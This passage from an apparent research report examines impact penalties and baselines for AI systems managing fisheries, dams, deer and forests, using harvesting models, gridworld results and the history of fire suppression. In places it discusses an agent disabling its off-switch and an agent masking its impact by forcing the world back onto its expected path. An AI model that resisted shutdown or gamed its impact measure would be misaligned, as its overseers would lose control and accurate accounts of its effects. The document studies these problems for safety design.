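Suppose the AI raises c by 0.01 in two cases. In the first, c starts at 2.00 and the stock is 7.32. In the second, c starts at 2.60 and the stock is 5.00, so the increase crosses the threshold at 2.604. The harvest immediately rises by 0.01 × x²/(1 + x²), so the biomass starts to fall by 0.0098 per time unit in the safe case and by 0.0096 in the disastrous one. A penalty that compares the worlds with and without the action a moment later would therefore be slightly smaller for the action that destroys the stock.

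| Time units after the change | Years, if r = 0.4 | Biomass lost, c raised from 2.00 | Biomass lost, c raised from 2.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.008 | 0.009 |
| 20 | 50 | 0.021 | 0.15 |
| 50 | 125 | 0.021 | 0.31 |
| 80 | 200 | 0.021 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 250 | 0.021 | 1.95 |
| 110 | 275 | 0.021 | 4.55 |

The safe stock settles 0.02 below its old level. The other stock declines slowly for a long time, because growth and harvest almost cancel between 5.0 and 4.5, and then falls from 4 to 1 in about 13 time units. The catch stays within 1 percent of 2.5 for the first 80 time units, so it gives no warning either.

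The damage appears sooner after a larger overshoot. If the AI raises c from 2.60 to 2.70, the stock falls to 0.5 after about 21 time units. Unfortunately, a cautious agent that moves in small steps will overshoot by very little, so the damage it causes will take the longest to appear.

SafeLife, the test based on the Game of Life, deliberately includes a similar problem. In some levels the agent can reach the exit through either a green pattern or a yellow one, and only the yellow pattern grows back after being disturbed. Wainwright and Eckersley note that the immediate local effects are much the same, so the agent needs considerable foresight to choose well. The fragile green pattern is also easier to walk through, and an agent that optimizes its reward will take that route.

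### What the simulator has to contain

A rollout can supply that foresight, but only if the simulator contains the threshold. Suppose a modeller has watched the stock fluctuate slightly around 5.0 and fitted a straight line to its response. That simulator would predict that raising c to 2.61 lowers the biomass by only 0.25. The true loss is 4.56, about 18 times as much. A longer rollout wouldn't help, because the simulated stock stays at 4.75.

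A simulator can also have a threshold in the wrong place. Liu and colleagues simulated communities of 100 species with delayed crowding. When 8 percent of the possible links between species were present, the populations began to oscillate at a delay of about 0.18. With 16 percent of the links, a delay of 0.09 was enough. A modeller who left out half the links in a community like this would think it could tolerate about twice the delay it really can.

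### How far ahead the rollout looks

In Turner and colleagues' 2019 gridworlds, episodes lasted at most 20 steps and the rollouts ran to step 9. With yearly steps and r = 0.4, nine steps of the harvesting model cover 3.6 time units. By then, the losses are 0.017 in the safe case and 0.032 in the disastrous one. A difference that small doesn't suggest that one stock is about to collapse.

Attainable utility preservation, which measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to collect other rewards, needs rollouts for another reason. Turner and colleagues illustrate it with an off-switch that will shut the agent down unless the agent disables it within two steps. The only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step the agent stays on. If the agent disables the switch at once, it can collect a discounted total of 1/(1 − γ). If it does nothing for one step, it can still disable the switch on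 the next and collect γ/(1 − γ), so the difference is 1. Compared with being shut down, the difference would be 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 at their γ of 0.996.

The one-step penalty is 250 times too small because it is calculated as if the agent will act perfectly from the next step onward. This also hides the damage to the fish stock, because one step after raising c to 2.61, the agent could still lower it and lose almost nothing. Its ability to reach other goals has hardly changed at that point, and the collapse shows up only in a rollout that leaves c at 2.61.

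SafeLife's side-effect score covers a much longer period, averaging the board over 1,000 steps after the episode ends. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) explains that a changing environment can amplify an effect long after the agent has stopped. Averaging over 1,000 time units in the harvesting model gives losses of 0.02 and 4.1, which is the correct result. But researchers compute the SafeLife score only once per episode, after it ends. An agent in training would need a comparable calculation for every action it considers.

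### What discounting leaves of late harm

In the rollout formula of Krakovna and colleagues, everything that happens after step n has a combined weight of γⁿ.

With γ at 0.99, that weight depends heavily on how often the agent acts. After ten years, about 30 percent of the weight remains if the agent acts monthly (0.99¹²⁰ ≈ 0.30), but almost none remains if it acts daily (0.99³⁶⁵⁰ ≈ 10⁻¹⁶). Keeping 30 percent with daily steps would take a γ of about 0.9997. A designer who copies a discount factor from a gridworld but changes the time step also changes how far into the future the penalty counts damage, perhaps without noticing.

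In the harvesting model, with one step per time unit and a γ of 0.99, the weighted losses are about 0.02 for the safe rise and 1.8 for the fatal one. With monthly steps, r = 0.4 and the same γ, the losses are 0.013 and 0.029. The penalty for the fatal rise is still about twice the other, but only because the stock declines a little faster in the early years. The collapse is about 3,000 months away and adds almost nothing to the penalty.

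The rollout penalizes the agent when it acts rather than when the damage appears, so the discount factor in the task reward doesn't shrink the penalty a second time. The designer can also give the rollout a higher discount factor than the task has, or leave it undiscounted. But an undiscounted rollout needs a fixed end, so the designer has to choose a date after which harm stops counting.

### Many small steps

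A stepwise baseline starts from the current state at every step, so earlier damage becomes part of the baseline. Suppose the AI raises c from 2.00 to 2.60 in 60 steps of 0.01 and lets the stock settle after each one. The first step lowers the biomass by 0.02 and the last by 0.18. All 60 steps together remove 2.32, almost a third of the stock, at an average of 0.04 per step.

The agent is penalized for all of this only once, while the extra catch continues every year. Suppose an agent has a perfect model, a scale factor of 1 and a task discount of 0.95 per time unit, and is penalized for the full eventual loss of biomass at each small rise in c. It will keep raising c to about 2.59. At that pressure, a sudden loss of 15 percent tips the stock, compared with 73 percent at the start. The penalty counts the missing biomass but not this loss of resilience. An inaction baseline fixed at the starting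 pressure would penalize the whole loss again at every time step. At a c of 2.60, the penalty would be 2.32 per time unit for an extra catch of 0.54, so the agent would have no reason to raise the pressure that far.

The stepwise baseline also causes a problem after a step that will make the stock collapse. Once c is at 2.61, doing nothing means leaving it there, and the baseline rollout ends in collapse. If the agent now lowers c to 2.60, the stock survives, and the two futures differ by 4.56. A penalty on all changes, like that of Turner and colleagues, is therefore as large for saving the stock as for making it collapse. A penalty on losses alone is zero for saving the stock, but it doesn't reward the agent for doing so. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses this kind of penalty, keeping the stepwise baseline and averaging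 only the negative changes.

Small steps can also come from different agents. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) warns that a series of AIs, each with a low impact, could have a large impact together. It suggests making each AI indifferent to the others' existence, but describes this as a patch for one problem and not a general solution. In a fishery, this indifference could make matters worse. If ten systems each set the quota for one fleet and ignore the other nine systems, none will detect that their combined pressure is about to cross the threshold.

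### Extinction debt

Delays of a century or more also appear outside the harvesting model. Tilman, May and colleagues (1994), in *Habitat destruction and the extinction debt*, modelled species that share a patchy habitat. In their model, even moderate destruction dooms the best competitor in the surviving patches, although it may be abundant there and die out only generations later. They called such extinctions a debt because they are future losses caused by destruction that has already happened.

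A simple model of this kind follows p, the share of all patches that the best competitor occupies:

dp/dt = kp(1 − D − p) − mp

Here k is the rate at which the species colonizes new patches, m is the rate at which it dies out in occupied patches, and D is the share of patches people have destroyed. Destruction leaves fewer places to colonize, so new populations no longer replace the ones that disappear, even though the species dies out no faster in the patches that remain.

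With k at 0.025 a year and m at 0.02, the species occupies 20 percent of an intact habitat. If people destroy 15 percent of the patches at random, it slowly declines to about 6 percent of the surviving patches and persists. If they destroy 25 percent, it is certain to die out. Yet after 20 years it occupies 19 percent of the surviving patches in the first case and 18 percent in the second. A penalty would register the cleared land at once if the AI's description of the world included land cover. But it would miss whether the species would survive, unless the simulator followed the colonization of patches for centuries.

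Habitat loss can leave an extinction debt, meaning extinctions that follow only after a delay. *Impacts of biodiversity-dependent ecosystem service debts on the safe operating space* cites estimates that half of these extinctions happen within 25 to 50 years. If half happen within 50 years, 99 percent happen within about 332 years. A 20-year rollout would then include only 24 percent of the eventual extinctions. An endless rollout with a discount factor of 0.95 a year would include them all, but at 21 percent of their full weight. Other estimates of how long a debt lasts range from 5 to 1,000 years. The delay also leaves time for repair, because restoring habitat can prevent extinctions that have not yet happened.

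Field evidence for extinction debts is mixed. *Evidence of Pervasive Legacy of Land Use Change on Dung Beetles* found that beetle communities in Central European pastures still reflect how people used the surrounding land more than 130 years ago. The number of beetles lagged further behind changes in land use than the number of species did. Some earlier studies of insects also found debts, but others found no effect of past land use.

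Ecologists usually detect a debt by collecting data on births and deaths, building a population model and running it forward, which is very like a rollout. But *Multiscale Threats Shape the Occurrence Dynamics of a Threatened Aquatic Salamander* points out that collecting such data is often impractical for species in rapid decline. An AI would face the same shortage of data, because debts are most common among large, rare, long-lived species that colonize slowly, and rare animals are hard to study in large numbers.

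### When every action changes everything

A long rollout creates a different problem in a chaotic system, where a tiny difference between two starting states soon becomes a large one. Take a population whose size in the next generation is

4x(1 − x/K)

where x is its present size and K, here 1, is the largest size it can reach. One population starts at 0.3. An AI removes a ten-thousandth of a unit from an identical population, which starts at 0.2999. After 13 generations the first stands at 0.99 and the second at 0.29. From then on they are effectively unrelated, and the average gap between them is 0.41.

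If the AI instead destroys half the habitat, K falls to 0.5, and the average gap between this population and the undisturbed one is 0.38. A penalty that compares single trajectories over a long period is therefore larger for removing a tiny part of the population than for destroying half its habitat.

Penalizing an agent for distant consequences pushes it towards inaction, because a scale factor high enough to prevent real harm also stops ordinary actions. Lindner and colleagues consider the problem less serious if only unusual actions set off large changes, because the agent can do its work without them. In a fishery, however, setting a quota is an ordinary action that can set off large changes. Better prediction strengthens the incentive towards inaction, since an agent with a crude simulator can't foresee most of the distant consequences and isn't penalized for them.

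Laboratory populations do show signs of chaos. *Chaos theory discloses triggers and drivers of plankton dynamics in stable environment* (Telesh, Schubert and colleagues, 2019) reports them at several levels of the food web in a year-long plankton experiment under constant conditions. *Intrinsic nonlinear dynamics drive single-species systems* describes four cultures of single-celled organisms kept free of outside disturbance. Two fluctuated in a chaos-like way, one appeared to follow a regular cycle, and the fourth gave no clear result. *Differences in initial abundances reveal divergent dynamic structures in Gause's predator–prey experiments* reports that repeat runs of Gause's classic experiments often diverged quickly despite similar starting numbers.

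*Synchronization and chaos in complex ecological communities with delayed interactions* (Ferraro, Grilletta and colleagues, 2025) shows that time delays alone can produce chaos in a model community where two species tend to have opposite effects on each other. How much this matters for a harvested stock is uncertain, because short records make chaos hard to tell from random noise and the experiments used very small organisms in containers.

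### Comparing probabilities instead of single futures

Armstrong and Levinstein proposed a way to handle chaotic effects before anyone had built the penalties described so far. In their example, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter gets apricots instead of biscuits, and partly for that reason votes for Alice, who wins. The breakfast changed the result in a way nobody could have predicted. Beforehand, Alice's chance of winning was about the same with either breakfast, so Armstrong and Levinstein think the AI's impact should count as low.

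They therefore compare probabilities. One version of their penalty is

R = max over V of |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|

where X means that the AI was turned on, ¬X means that it wasn't, and V is a description of the world in terms of a great many measurements, such as the air pressure in Dhaka. R is the largest change in the probability of any one description.

Comparing long-run distributions works well for the chaotic population. Removing a ten-thousandth of a unit changes the population's size in every later generation but not how often it is large or small, so the distributions are identical and the penalty is zero. Destroying half the habitat halves every size in the distribution. The earth-mover distance, which is the average distance probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other, is then 0.25, so the penalty correctly ranks destroying the habitat as the larger impact.

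In 2021 Lindner and colleagues knew of no training penalty that compared probabilities in this way, though SafeLife's test score already did something similar. To compute it, Wainwright and Eckersley take the 1,000 board states that follow the end of an episode, work out how often each cell is alive, and measure the earth-mover distance between these frequencies and those of a board the agent never touched. Chance alone produces a deviation of about 10 percent of the average number of randomly changing cells. Since this error shrinks with the square root of the number of states, reducing it to 1 percent would take 100,000 states.

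Thresholds cause more trouble for this method than chaos does. Wainwright and Eckersley sample one long run instead of many separate ones, assuming it will pass through all the typical states. That is reasonable in SafeLife, where patterns settle or regrow quickly. But a stock with two stable states can stay near one of them for the whole run, and the sample then can't be used to estimate the chance of ending up in the other. Estimating that chance requires many rollouts with different random shocks, and the simulator has to model both the shocks and the threshold correctly.

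R in particular handles severity poorly. If an action raises the chance of a collapse from 1 to 2 percent, R rises by no more than 0.01, and the same limit applies to a one-point rise in the chance of a slightly smaller catch. The earth-mover distance handles severity better because it also counts how far the biomass falls. With a possible loss of 4.56, one extra percentage point of risk adds about 0.05 to the distance. That is still little more than an average step in the climb from 2.00 to 2.60, so many such risks could accumulate under a stepwise baseline.

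Armstrong and Levinstein also consider measuring impact by whether someone examining the world at a later time, perhaps 50 years on, could tell that the AI had been turned on. Fifty years after the fatal rise in the harvesting model, the stock is only 3 percent smaller than it would have been. A survey with a 10 percent error would not reveal the difference.

An older objection appears in a comment on the forum post *The mathematics of reduced impact*, which had already proposed comparing probability distributions over future worlds. The commenter argued that an AI with such a penalty might keep its measured impact low by intervening on a huge scale to cancel every butterfly effect and force the world back onto its expected path. A fishery system could do this in a small way by stocking and culling to hold the biomass at its predicted average. A penalty that compares only averages would not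 discourage this, but one that compares whole distributions would, because a stock held on a fixed path varies less than a natural one.

### What the penalty adds to an ecosystem model

If the simulator is accurate, an agent that maximizes the long-run catch without discounting will avoid the collapse anyway, because the collapsed stock yields 0.42 per time unit instead of 2.5 and so lowers the task reward. The designer can also read the threshold from the model and forbid any c above 2.5, which reduces the catch by 3 percent and needs no scale factor.

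The penalty still helps with effects that the model predicts and the reward leaves out, such as hunger among sea lions. It can also cover a longer period than the reward, which matters when the agent discounts future catches. The penalty provides these benefits only if ecologists have included the sea lions and the slow processes in the model.

An agent doesn't need a simulator if it learns from experience which actions cause lasting damage, as Turner and colleagues' SafeLife agents did. But those agents could ruin many boards while learning. A fishery system would need records from many stocks that had crossed a threshold, and few such records exist.

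Without a model or those records, the agent is penalized only for visible change. The penalty can't distinguish the step from 2.60 to 2.61 from the step from 2.00 to 2.01, so a scale factor high enough to prevent one will tend to prevent the other. It may still make the agent change the quota more slowly, which gives managers more surveys between steps. In the harvesting model, they could save the stock by returning c to 2.60 within about 66 time units of the fatal step, or 165 years at r = 0.4. The managers would have to make that decision themselves, because a stepwise penalty on all changes is about as large for lowering the pressure as for raising it.

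## What should the AI's effects be compared with in an ecosystem that never stands still?

Suppose an AI takes over the deer cull on an island without wolves. The herd of 1,000 grows by 20 percent a year, and the previous managers shot 200 deer a year to protect young trees. If the AI continues the cull, the herd stays at 1,000. If it stops and food doesn't run short, the herd grows to 2,488 after five years. The table shows the deviation in the fifth year under each of the three baselines from the gridworlds.

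| Baseline | AI continues the cull | AI stops the cull |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 0 deer | 1,488 deer |
| Inaction | 1,488 deer | 0 deer |
| Stepwise inaction | 200 deer | 0 deer |

Both inaction baselines favor ending the cull because they compare the herd with one that nobody shoots. Using the starting state as the baseline gives the sensible answer, which is to keep culling, but only because the managers had already brought the herd to the size they wanted.

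### When doing nothing is dangerous

Lindner and colleagues note that inaction is a safe policy for a cleaning robot, but many landscapes depend on constant management. Suppose a dam's reservoir has room for another 100 million cubic metres of water, and a storm brings in 600 cubic metres a second while the gates let out 200. If an AI leaves the gates as they are, the reservoir fills in just under three days and then overflows.

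A week-long rollout of the inaction policy therefore ends in a flood, so a penalty on all change penalizes the AI for preventing it. Under the same baseline, the AI also escapes a penalty for smaller harms. If it opens the gates so abruptly that the surge washes away salmon eggs downstream, the loss adds nothing to the penalty, because the flood would have destroyed the eggs too. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road. Doing nothing at any point would lead to a crash, so the agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

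"Do nothing" is also ambiguous at a dam, where the AI could leave the gates as they are, close them, or return them to the human operators. Armstrong and Levinstein compare the world with one in which nobody ever turned the AI on. In that world the operators would still be running the dam, and the island's managers would still be shooting 200 deer a year. This baseline removes the absurd results above, but the designer needs a model of what those people would have done, and their mistakes become part of the baseline.

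### Baselines that have already shifted

A baseline can also be wrong because the ecosystem was damaged before the AI arrived. Daniel Pauly described the human version of this problem in 1995 as the shifting baseline syndrome. Each generation of fisheries scientists tends to treat the stocks they saw at the start of their careers as normal and to measure later losses against them. If a stock shrinks by 20 percent during each of four successive careers, it loses 59 percent in total, though each scientist sees only a 20 percent decline.

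With software, the baseline can shift much faster. Suppose an agency replaces its AI every two years, and each version uses the fish stock at the time it starts as its baseline. If each version reduces the stock by 2 percent, a third of the fish are gone after 40 years, though no version recorded a deviation above 2 percent.

The simulator can have the same fault. A model of northern cod fitted only to the past 30 years would include no data from before the collapse, so its estimate of the unfished stock might be far too low. Older records would help, but they come from a sea with different temperatures and amounts of food, and the old abundance may no longer be possible.

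### What happens when managers hold nature still

A penalty for distance from the starting state gives an AI an incentive to stop natural change, as it did on the sushi belt. Suppose an AI began managing a Canadian forest between two of the spruce budworm outbreaks that Holling described. It would lose reward in the next outbreak unless it killed the insects.

People in New Brunswick did this without an AI when they began spraying the forest with insecticide from aircraft in the early 1950s to control budworm. Holling (1996), in *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience*, reports that the spraying kept more trees alive and protected the pulp industry, which built more mills. But moderate numbers of budworm persisted over large areas and slowly weakened the mature trees. The forest also became more uniform, which Holling thought made it vulnerable to a worse outbreak than any before.

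The crisis came in another form. Rising oil prices and public concern about health made spraying more expensive. In the late 1970s a forest inventory found too little wood to supply the existing mills, as computer models had predicted. Both past logging and the budworm had contributed to the shortage. The province then passed a law that reorganized logging licences and forest management. Holling considers the result a hesitant move towards a more sustainable system.

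Holling and Meffe (1996), in *Command and control and the pathology of natural resource management*, argue that such cases follow a pattern in which managers reduce an ecosystem's natural variation and the ecosystem loses resilience. Early success leads the agency to cut research and monitoring and focus on controlling the ecosystem more efficiently, while the industry comes to depend on that control. Holling and Meffe propose a "Golden Rule" that managers should keep the critical types and ranges of natural variation.

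Steady, moderate grazing can do this kind of damage. In the savannas of eastern and southern Africa, wild herds used to graze hard and then move on. The hard grazing favored deep-rooted grasses that survive drought, and the pauses favored more productive grasses that don't. Ranchers replaced this cycle with a constant, moderate number of cattle. According to Holling, the productive grasses then took over, and the next drought could turn the land to shrubs.

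### A century of fighting fires

The United States has done something similar with fire. In August 1910, fires in the northern Rockies killed more than 90 people, 78 of them firefighters. Congress doubled the Forest Service's budget the next year, according to the National Interagency Fire Center's *The History of Wildland Firefighting*. In 1935 the agency adopted the 10 a.m. policy, which required crews to put out every fire by 10 o'clock the morning after it was reported.

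By the 1960s, researchers had noticed that putting out small fires left more fuel for large ones. The Forest Service began to let some remote fires burn and abandoned the 10 a.m. policy in 1978. In 1988, fires in and around Yellowstone National Park burned 1.4 million acres. CalMatters' *What is the 10 am rule?* (2026) quotes the journalist Tim Egan, who blames these and other big fires on timber that should have burned earlier. That explanation is doubtful for much of Yellowstone, where the high forests had very large fires long before anyone tried to stop them.

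Fire suppression lets fuel build up over decades, but it also has an immediate effect. Crews can easily put out mild fires but often fail against intense ones, so the fires that escape are worse than average. Kreider, Higuera and colleagues (2024), in *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change*, measured this effect by simulating thousands of fires with identical weather, fuel and ignitions, varying only how hard crews fought them.

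| Simulated result | No suppression | Maximum suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Share of burned area from the largest 1 percent of fires | 4 percent | 91 percent |
| Time for yearly burned area to double as the climate dries | 39 years | 14 years |

In the simulations, maximum suppression more than doubled the share of each fire that burned at high severity, compared with no suppression. It raised average severity by as much as about a century of drying under a high-emissions climate scenario. When crews instead concentrated on the more intense fires and let more of the mild ones burn, the high-severity share was 15 to 17 percent lower than with no suppression.

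Suppression still reduced the total area burned in these simulations. Kreider and colleagues used a model because people fight at least some fires in almost every landscape, so nobody has confirmed the size of the effect in the field.

The old policy has now largely returned. In April 2026 the U.S. Forest Service's *Chiefs 2026 Fire Letter of Intent* (2026) put every unplanned fire on national forest land under a full suppression strategy, though the agency still sets planned fires to reduce fuel. Associated Press' *'Full suppression'* (2026) calls the focus on suppression a sharp reversal of a decades-long trend towards using fire as a tool.

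The letter points out that in 2025 the national forests had the most fire starts since 2016 but burned little more than half the ten-year average area. The West then had its worst fire season in years, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *The Trump administration upended how we fight wildfires* (2026). Neither year settles the argument, because weather strongly affects any one season and fuel builds up slowly. But an AI that lost reward for every burned acre would probably adopt the 10 a.m. policy on its own, and by that measure 2025 would look like a success.

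### Can steadier yields bring a collapse closer?

These histories don't prove that suppressing variation causes collapse. Cox (2016), in *The Pathology of Command and Control*, warns that researchers have stated the theory too loosely to test it reliably, and adds that some central control is unavoidable or even desirable. Holling himself offers a counterexample in mammals and birds, which flourish while holding their body temperature within a narrow band close to the lethal limit. He finds that they survive a smaller range of body temperatures than cold-blooded animals, about 20 degrees Celsius compared with 30 to 40. But they regulate temperature through five overlapping mechanisms, whereas a management agency often relies on one.

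Models allow a cleaner test because a researcher can change only the variation. *Allowing variance may enlarge the safe operating space for exploited ecosystems* (Carpenter, Brock and colleagues, 2015) used three models with thresholds. In each, a manager reduced the variation over periods of a few years by partly offsetting the effects of recent shocks.

The first model represents Lake Mendota in Wisconsin. Without random shocks, the lake stays clear while it receives less than 1.47 grams of phosphorus per square metre a year, and it becomes permanently murky above 1.84. A sewage plant smoothed its phosphorus releases, which made water quality steadier from year to year, but the lake then left its clear state at a lower average phosphorus load.

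The second model is a harvested fish population with two stable states. The population collapsed at a lower harvesting pressure when the manager smoothed either the environmental shocks or the catch. An AI with a reward for steady catches, like one of the walleye rewards, would have a reason to smooth the catch.

In the third model, cattle graze land where grass competes with woody plants. The manager kept the grass steady by controlling the woody plants with methods such as cutting, burning or herbicide. Without this control, the grass declined smoothly as the number of cattle rose, but with it, the grass collapsed at a lower number of cattle and woody plants took over.

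In all three models, the variation moved to longer timescales. This is dangerous because a long run of bad years can push a stock across a threshold that scattered bad years would not. Suppose yearly shocks to a stock keep the same overall size, but the correlation between one year and the next rises from 0 to 0.5. The typical change from year to year falls by 29 percent, so the stock's surroundings look calmer. But bad years now tend to come in runs, and the sum of the shocks over several decades varies about 73 percent more.

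Smoothing also hides the early-warning signals described earlier, because variance can't give a reliable warning if the manager is holding it down.

Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that they tested a limited family of models. All three models had thresholds built in, so the results may not apply to ecosystems without thresholds. Smoothing the catch also slightly raised the average harvest, which would itself bring a collapse closer. And in many ecosystems nobody can smooth the environmental shocks. The models show that steadier yields can shrink the range of safe exploitation, but they don't measure how often this happens in real fisheries or pastures.

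### Restoration as an impact

If an AI takes over an ecosystem that people have already damaged, the best thing it could do may be to change it a great deal. In the harvesting model from the earlier sections, a collapsed stock has a biomass of 0.44 at a pressure of 2.60. If the AI lowers the pressure to 1.75, the stock eventually climbs to 7.79. That deviates from inaction by 7.35, whereas causing the collapse deviated by 4.56. A penalty on all change is therefore 61 percent larger for restoring the stock than for destroying it. A penalty on losses alone is zero when the stock grows, so it at least doesn't discourage restoration.

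The vase belt shows another advantage of counting only losses. With an inaction baseline, every agent that Krakovna and colleagues penalized for all change put the rescued vase back on the belt to break. When they counted only losses and didn't discount, the agent left the rescued vase off the belt. It could have put the vase back at any time, so moving it had closed off no options and there was no penalty to undo. Similarly, a fishery system penalized for all change could have a reason to fish a stock down again after earning a reward for rebuilding it.

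But counting only losses gives the agent no reason to leave its off-switch alone, as the gridworlds showed. A designer could try penalizing every change in the AI's own power but only losses in the ecosystem. The designer would then have to sort effects into those two groups, but control over a dam or a fleet belongs in both.

Neither a penalty on all change nor a penalty on losses gives an AI a reason to do good beyond its task. Lindner and colleagues imagine an agent that finds a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air while doing other work. The first penalty would discourage this, and the second would at best have no effect.

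### Who decides what counts as a loss?

A penalty on losses requires a list of things that are good to have more of, but in an ecosystem, more of one thing usually means less of another. When researchers added bass to Peter Lake, the small fish declined. An AI that counts the biomass of every species equally would be penalized for the decline in prey when it brings back a predator. It would also be penalized for each pink salmon removed from Norway's rivers, even though Norway wants fewer of them there.

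The result of the comparison also depends on when it is made. In the restoration above, the catch falls by about a third as soon as the AI lowers the pressure, then later rises to four times its old level. People who live from fishing this year and people who will fish in 30 years could reasonably disagree about whether the AI has caused a loss.

Attainable utility preservation lets a designer express such judgments by choosing auxiliary rewards and their weights. Lindner and colleagues point out that this brings back the original difficulty, because the designer can get those rewards wrong just as easily as the task reward.

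The designer may also be the wrong person to make this choice. In Cox's account of command and control, a central authority and its technical experts often impose a simplified goal with little input from the people who use the resource. A penalty's weights could become such a goal, especially if they are hidden in software.

The American dispute over wildfire is partly about who decides when a fire may burn. Brian Fennessy, chief of the federal Wildland Fire Service, argues that firefighters, not land agencies, will decide (Richards, 2026, *Trump's fire chief defends crackdown on letting wildfires burn*). Whoever decides risks more blame for letting a fire burn than for putting it out. Bobbie Scopa, a veteran firefighter, told CalMatters that people who deliberately leave a fire burning "own every bad thing that can happen". Nobody faces similar blame when a forest burns severely decades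 after crews put out all its mild fires. Penalizing an AI based on complaints or recorded damage would create the same bias.

### Other possible baselines

One alternative is to replace the single baseline state with a range. Keane (2013), in *Disturbance Regimes and the Historical Range of Variation in Terrestrial Ecosystems*, defines the historical range of variation as the full range of landscape characteristics that occurred in the past. If a quantity x has varied between L and U, the deviation could be

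d = max(L − x, x − U, 0)

which is zero anywhere inside the range. The AI would then have no reason to stop an ordinary budworm outbreak or a mild fire.

This needs records that go back far enough, or reconstructions from evidence such as tree rings and lake sediments. Someone also has to choose the period, and a range from a cooler century may be unachievable today. Unless the penalty also compares whole distributions, an AI can hold x at the middle of the range forever without being penalized.

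A state inside the historical range can still be dangerous if the pressure on the ecosystem has changed. In the harvesting model, a stock of 3 recovers at a pressure of 2.0 because it is above the tipping biomass of 2.00. At a pressure of 2.5, the tipping biomass rises to 3.69, and the same stock collapses.

Lindner and colleagues suggest another baseline, a policy that experts know to be safe. This could be the operators' rulebook for the dam and the existing cull for the deer. The designer has to turn the policy into a program that can act in any situation, including ones the experts never faced. Lindner and colleagues warn that this takes a lot of time and isn't always possible.

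Experts can also be wrong for a long time. The 10 a.m. policy was the official expert approach for more than 40 years, and using it as the baseline would have meant penalizing an AI for letting a harmless fire burn in a remote forest. An expert baseline therefore works best where the policy has a long record of good results and managers have kept checking them.

A legislature or regulator could instead set the reference state. The European Union's Water Framework Directive, adopted in 2000, grades the ecology of rivers and lakes by how far it differs from conditions with little or no human disturbance. People outside the design team can debate a standard like this in public and challenge it in court. It also allows for restoration, since a damaged river moves closer to the reference as it recovers.

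To use such a standard in a penalty, the designer needs quantities that the AI can measure often enough to learn from. The law also has to cover cases where the reference state can no longer be reached, as may be true in warming water. Someone has to control revisions, because lowering the standard reduces the penalty without improving the ecosystem, much as the falling limit for northern cod improved the stock's rating. If the agency calculated the penalty under both the old and the new standard after each revision, people could see how much of any reduction came from the revision itself.

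## Which ecological changes can be undone, and at what cost?

A legal standard sets the state a river should be in, but managers may not be able to get it there. Calling damage "reversible" can mean that some physically possible sequence of events would bring back the old state, that managers can restore it with the tools they have, or that it can be restored within a useful time or at an acceptable cost. Northern cod, for example, began to rebuild after Canada closed the fishery in 1992, but far too slowly for the people who had lost their jobs.

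The reachability measures from the gridworlds capture some of these meanings. Reachability assumes that the agent follows the best possible policy, so the result depends on which actions the simulator allows. If the simulator lets the agent close a fishery that no government would close, reachability measures what is possible in principle, not what the manager can do. Krakovna and colleagues show that with a discount factor of 1, reachability is the probability of ever getting back, so a return in 500 years counts as much as a return next year.

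A deadline is another way to include time. Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, define the degree of reversibility of action a in state s as

φ_K(s, a) = max over π of P(the agent is back in s within K steps)

where π is the policy the agent follows after the action. They also define a version for one fixed policy, which shows whether the agent will return if it behaves as it usually does.

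| Meaning of "reversible" | Measure that captures it |
|---|---|
| Possible in principle | Undiscounted reachability, if the simulator allows every conceivable action |
| Possible with the manager's tools | Undiscounted reachability, if the simulator allows only those tools |
| Possible within a useful time | Discounted reachability, or φ_K with a deadline |
| Possible at an acceptable cost | None of these |

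*Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of how language-model agents can revise work they have already begun, classes an action as irreversible if nothing can compensate for it or if the compensation is prohibitively expensive. Someone still has to decide what counts as prohibitively expensive.

### A collapse that counts as no loss

In the harvesting model, raising the pressure c from 2.60 to 2.61 makes the stock collapse from 5.00 to 0.44. Because of hysteresis, returning c to 2.60 doesn't bring the stock back. Managers could instead cut the pressure further, hold it there until the stock is back at 5.00, and then return it to 2.60. The table, calculated for this report from the model's equation with r = 0.4 a year, shows how long this takes and how much catch the fleet gives up.

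| Pressure during recovery | Cut from 2.61 | Years until the stock is back at 5.00 | Catch forgone, in years of the old catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.80 | 31 percent | Never (it settles at 1.0) | No limit |
| 1.75 | 33 percent | 93 | 54 |
| 1.30 | 50 percent | 21 | 14 |
| 0 | 100 percent | 8 | 8 |

This collapse does not reduce undiscounted reachability, because the managers can close the fishery, wait for the stock to grow, and then reach any stock size that was possible before. With yearly steps and a discount factor of 0.99, unreachability is only 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, because it is calculated for the fastest route, complete closure. It stays at 0.08 even if the managers are certain to choose the 33 percent cut and wait 93 years.

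Under the measures of Grinsztajn and colleagues, whether the collapse is reversible depends on the deadline and the policy. It is irreversible with a deadline of five years but reversible with ten. Under a fixed policy that never cuts the pressure by more than 30 percent, the chance of return is zero.

None of these numbers includes the forgone catch. Attainable utility preservation can include it if the catch is one of the auxiliary rewards, since the agent can collect less of that reward while the stock rebuilds, but the designer then has to list each loss in advance. Timing matters too. Closing the fishery loses the least catch in total, but the people who fish now bear all of that loss within eight years.

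### How fast do damaged ecosystems recover?

Jones and Schmitz (2009) gave an optimistic answer in *Rapid Recovery of Damaged Ecosystems*. They collected 240 studies of ecosystems after disturbances such as logging, oil spills and overfishing. Everything the researchers measured had recovered in 83 studies, some of it in 90, and none of it in 67. Where recovery occurred, it took 42 years on average in forests and typically around 10 years elsewhere. Only 5 percent of the studies showed conclusively that an ecosystem was stuck in another state.

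These averages leave out variables that had not recovered, so they make recovery look faster than it is. But some of the variables counted as unrecovered may still recover, because in 54 percent of the studies that reported them, the researchers had probably stopped monitoring too soon to tell.

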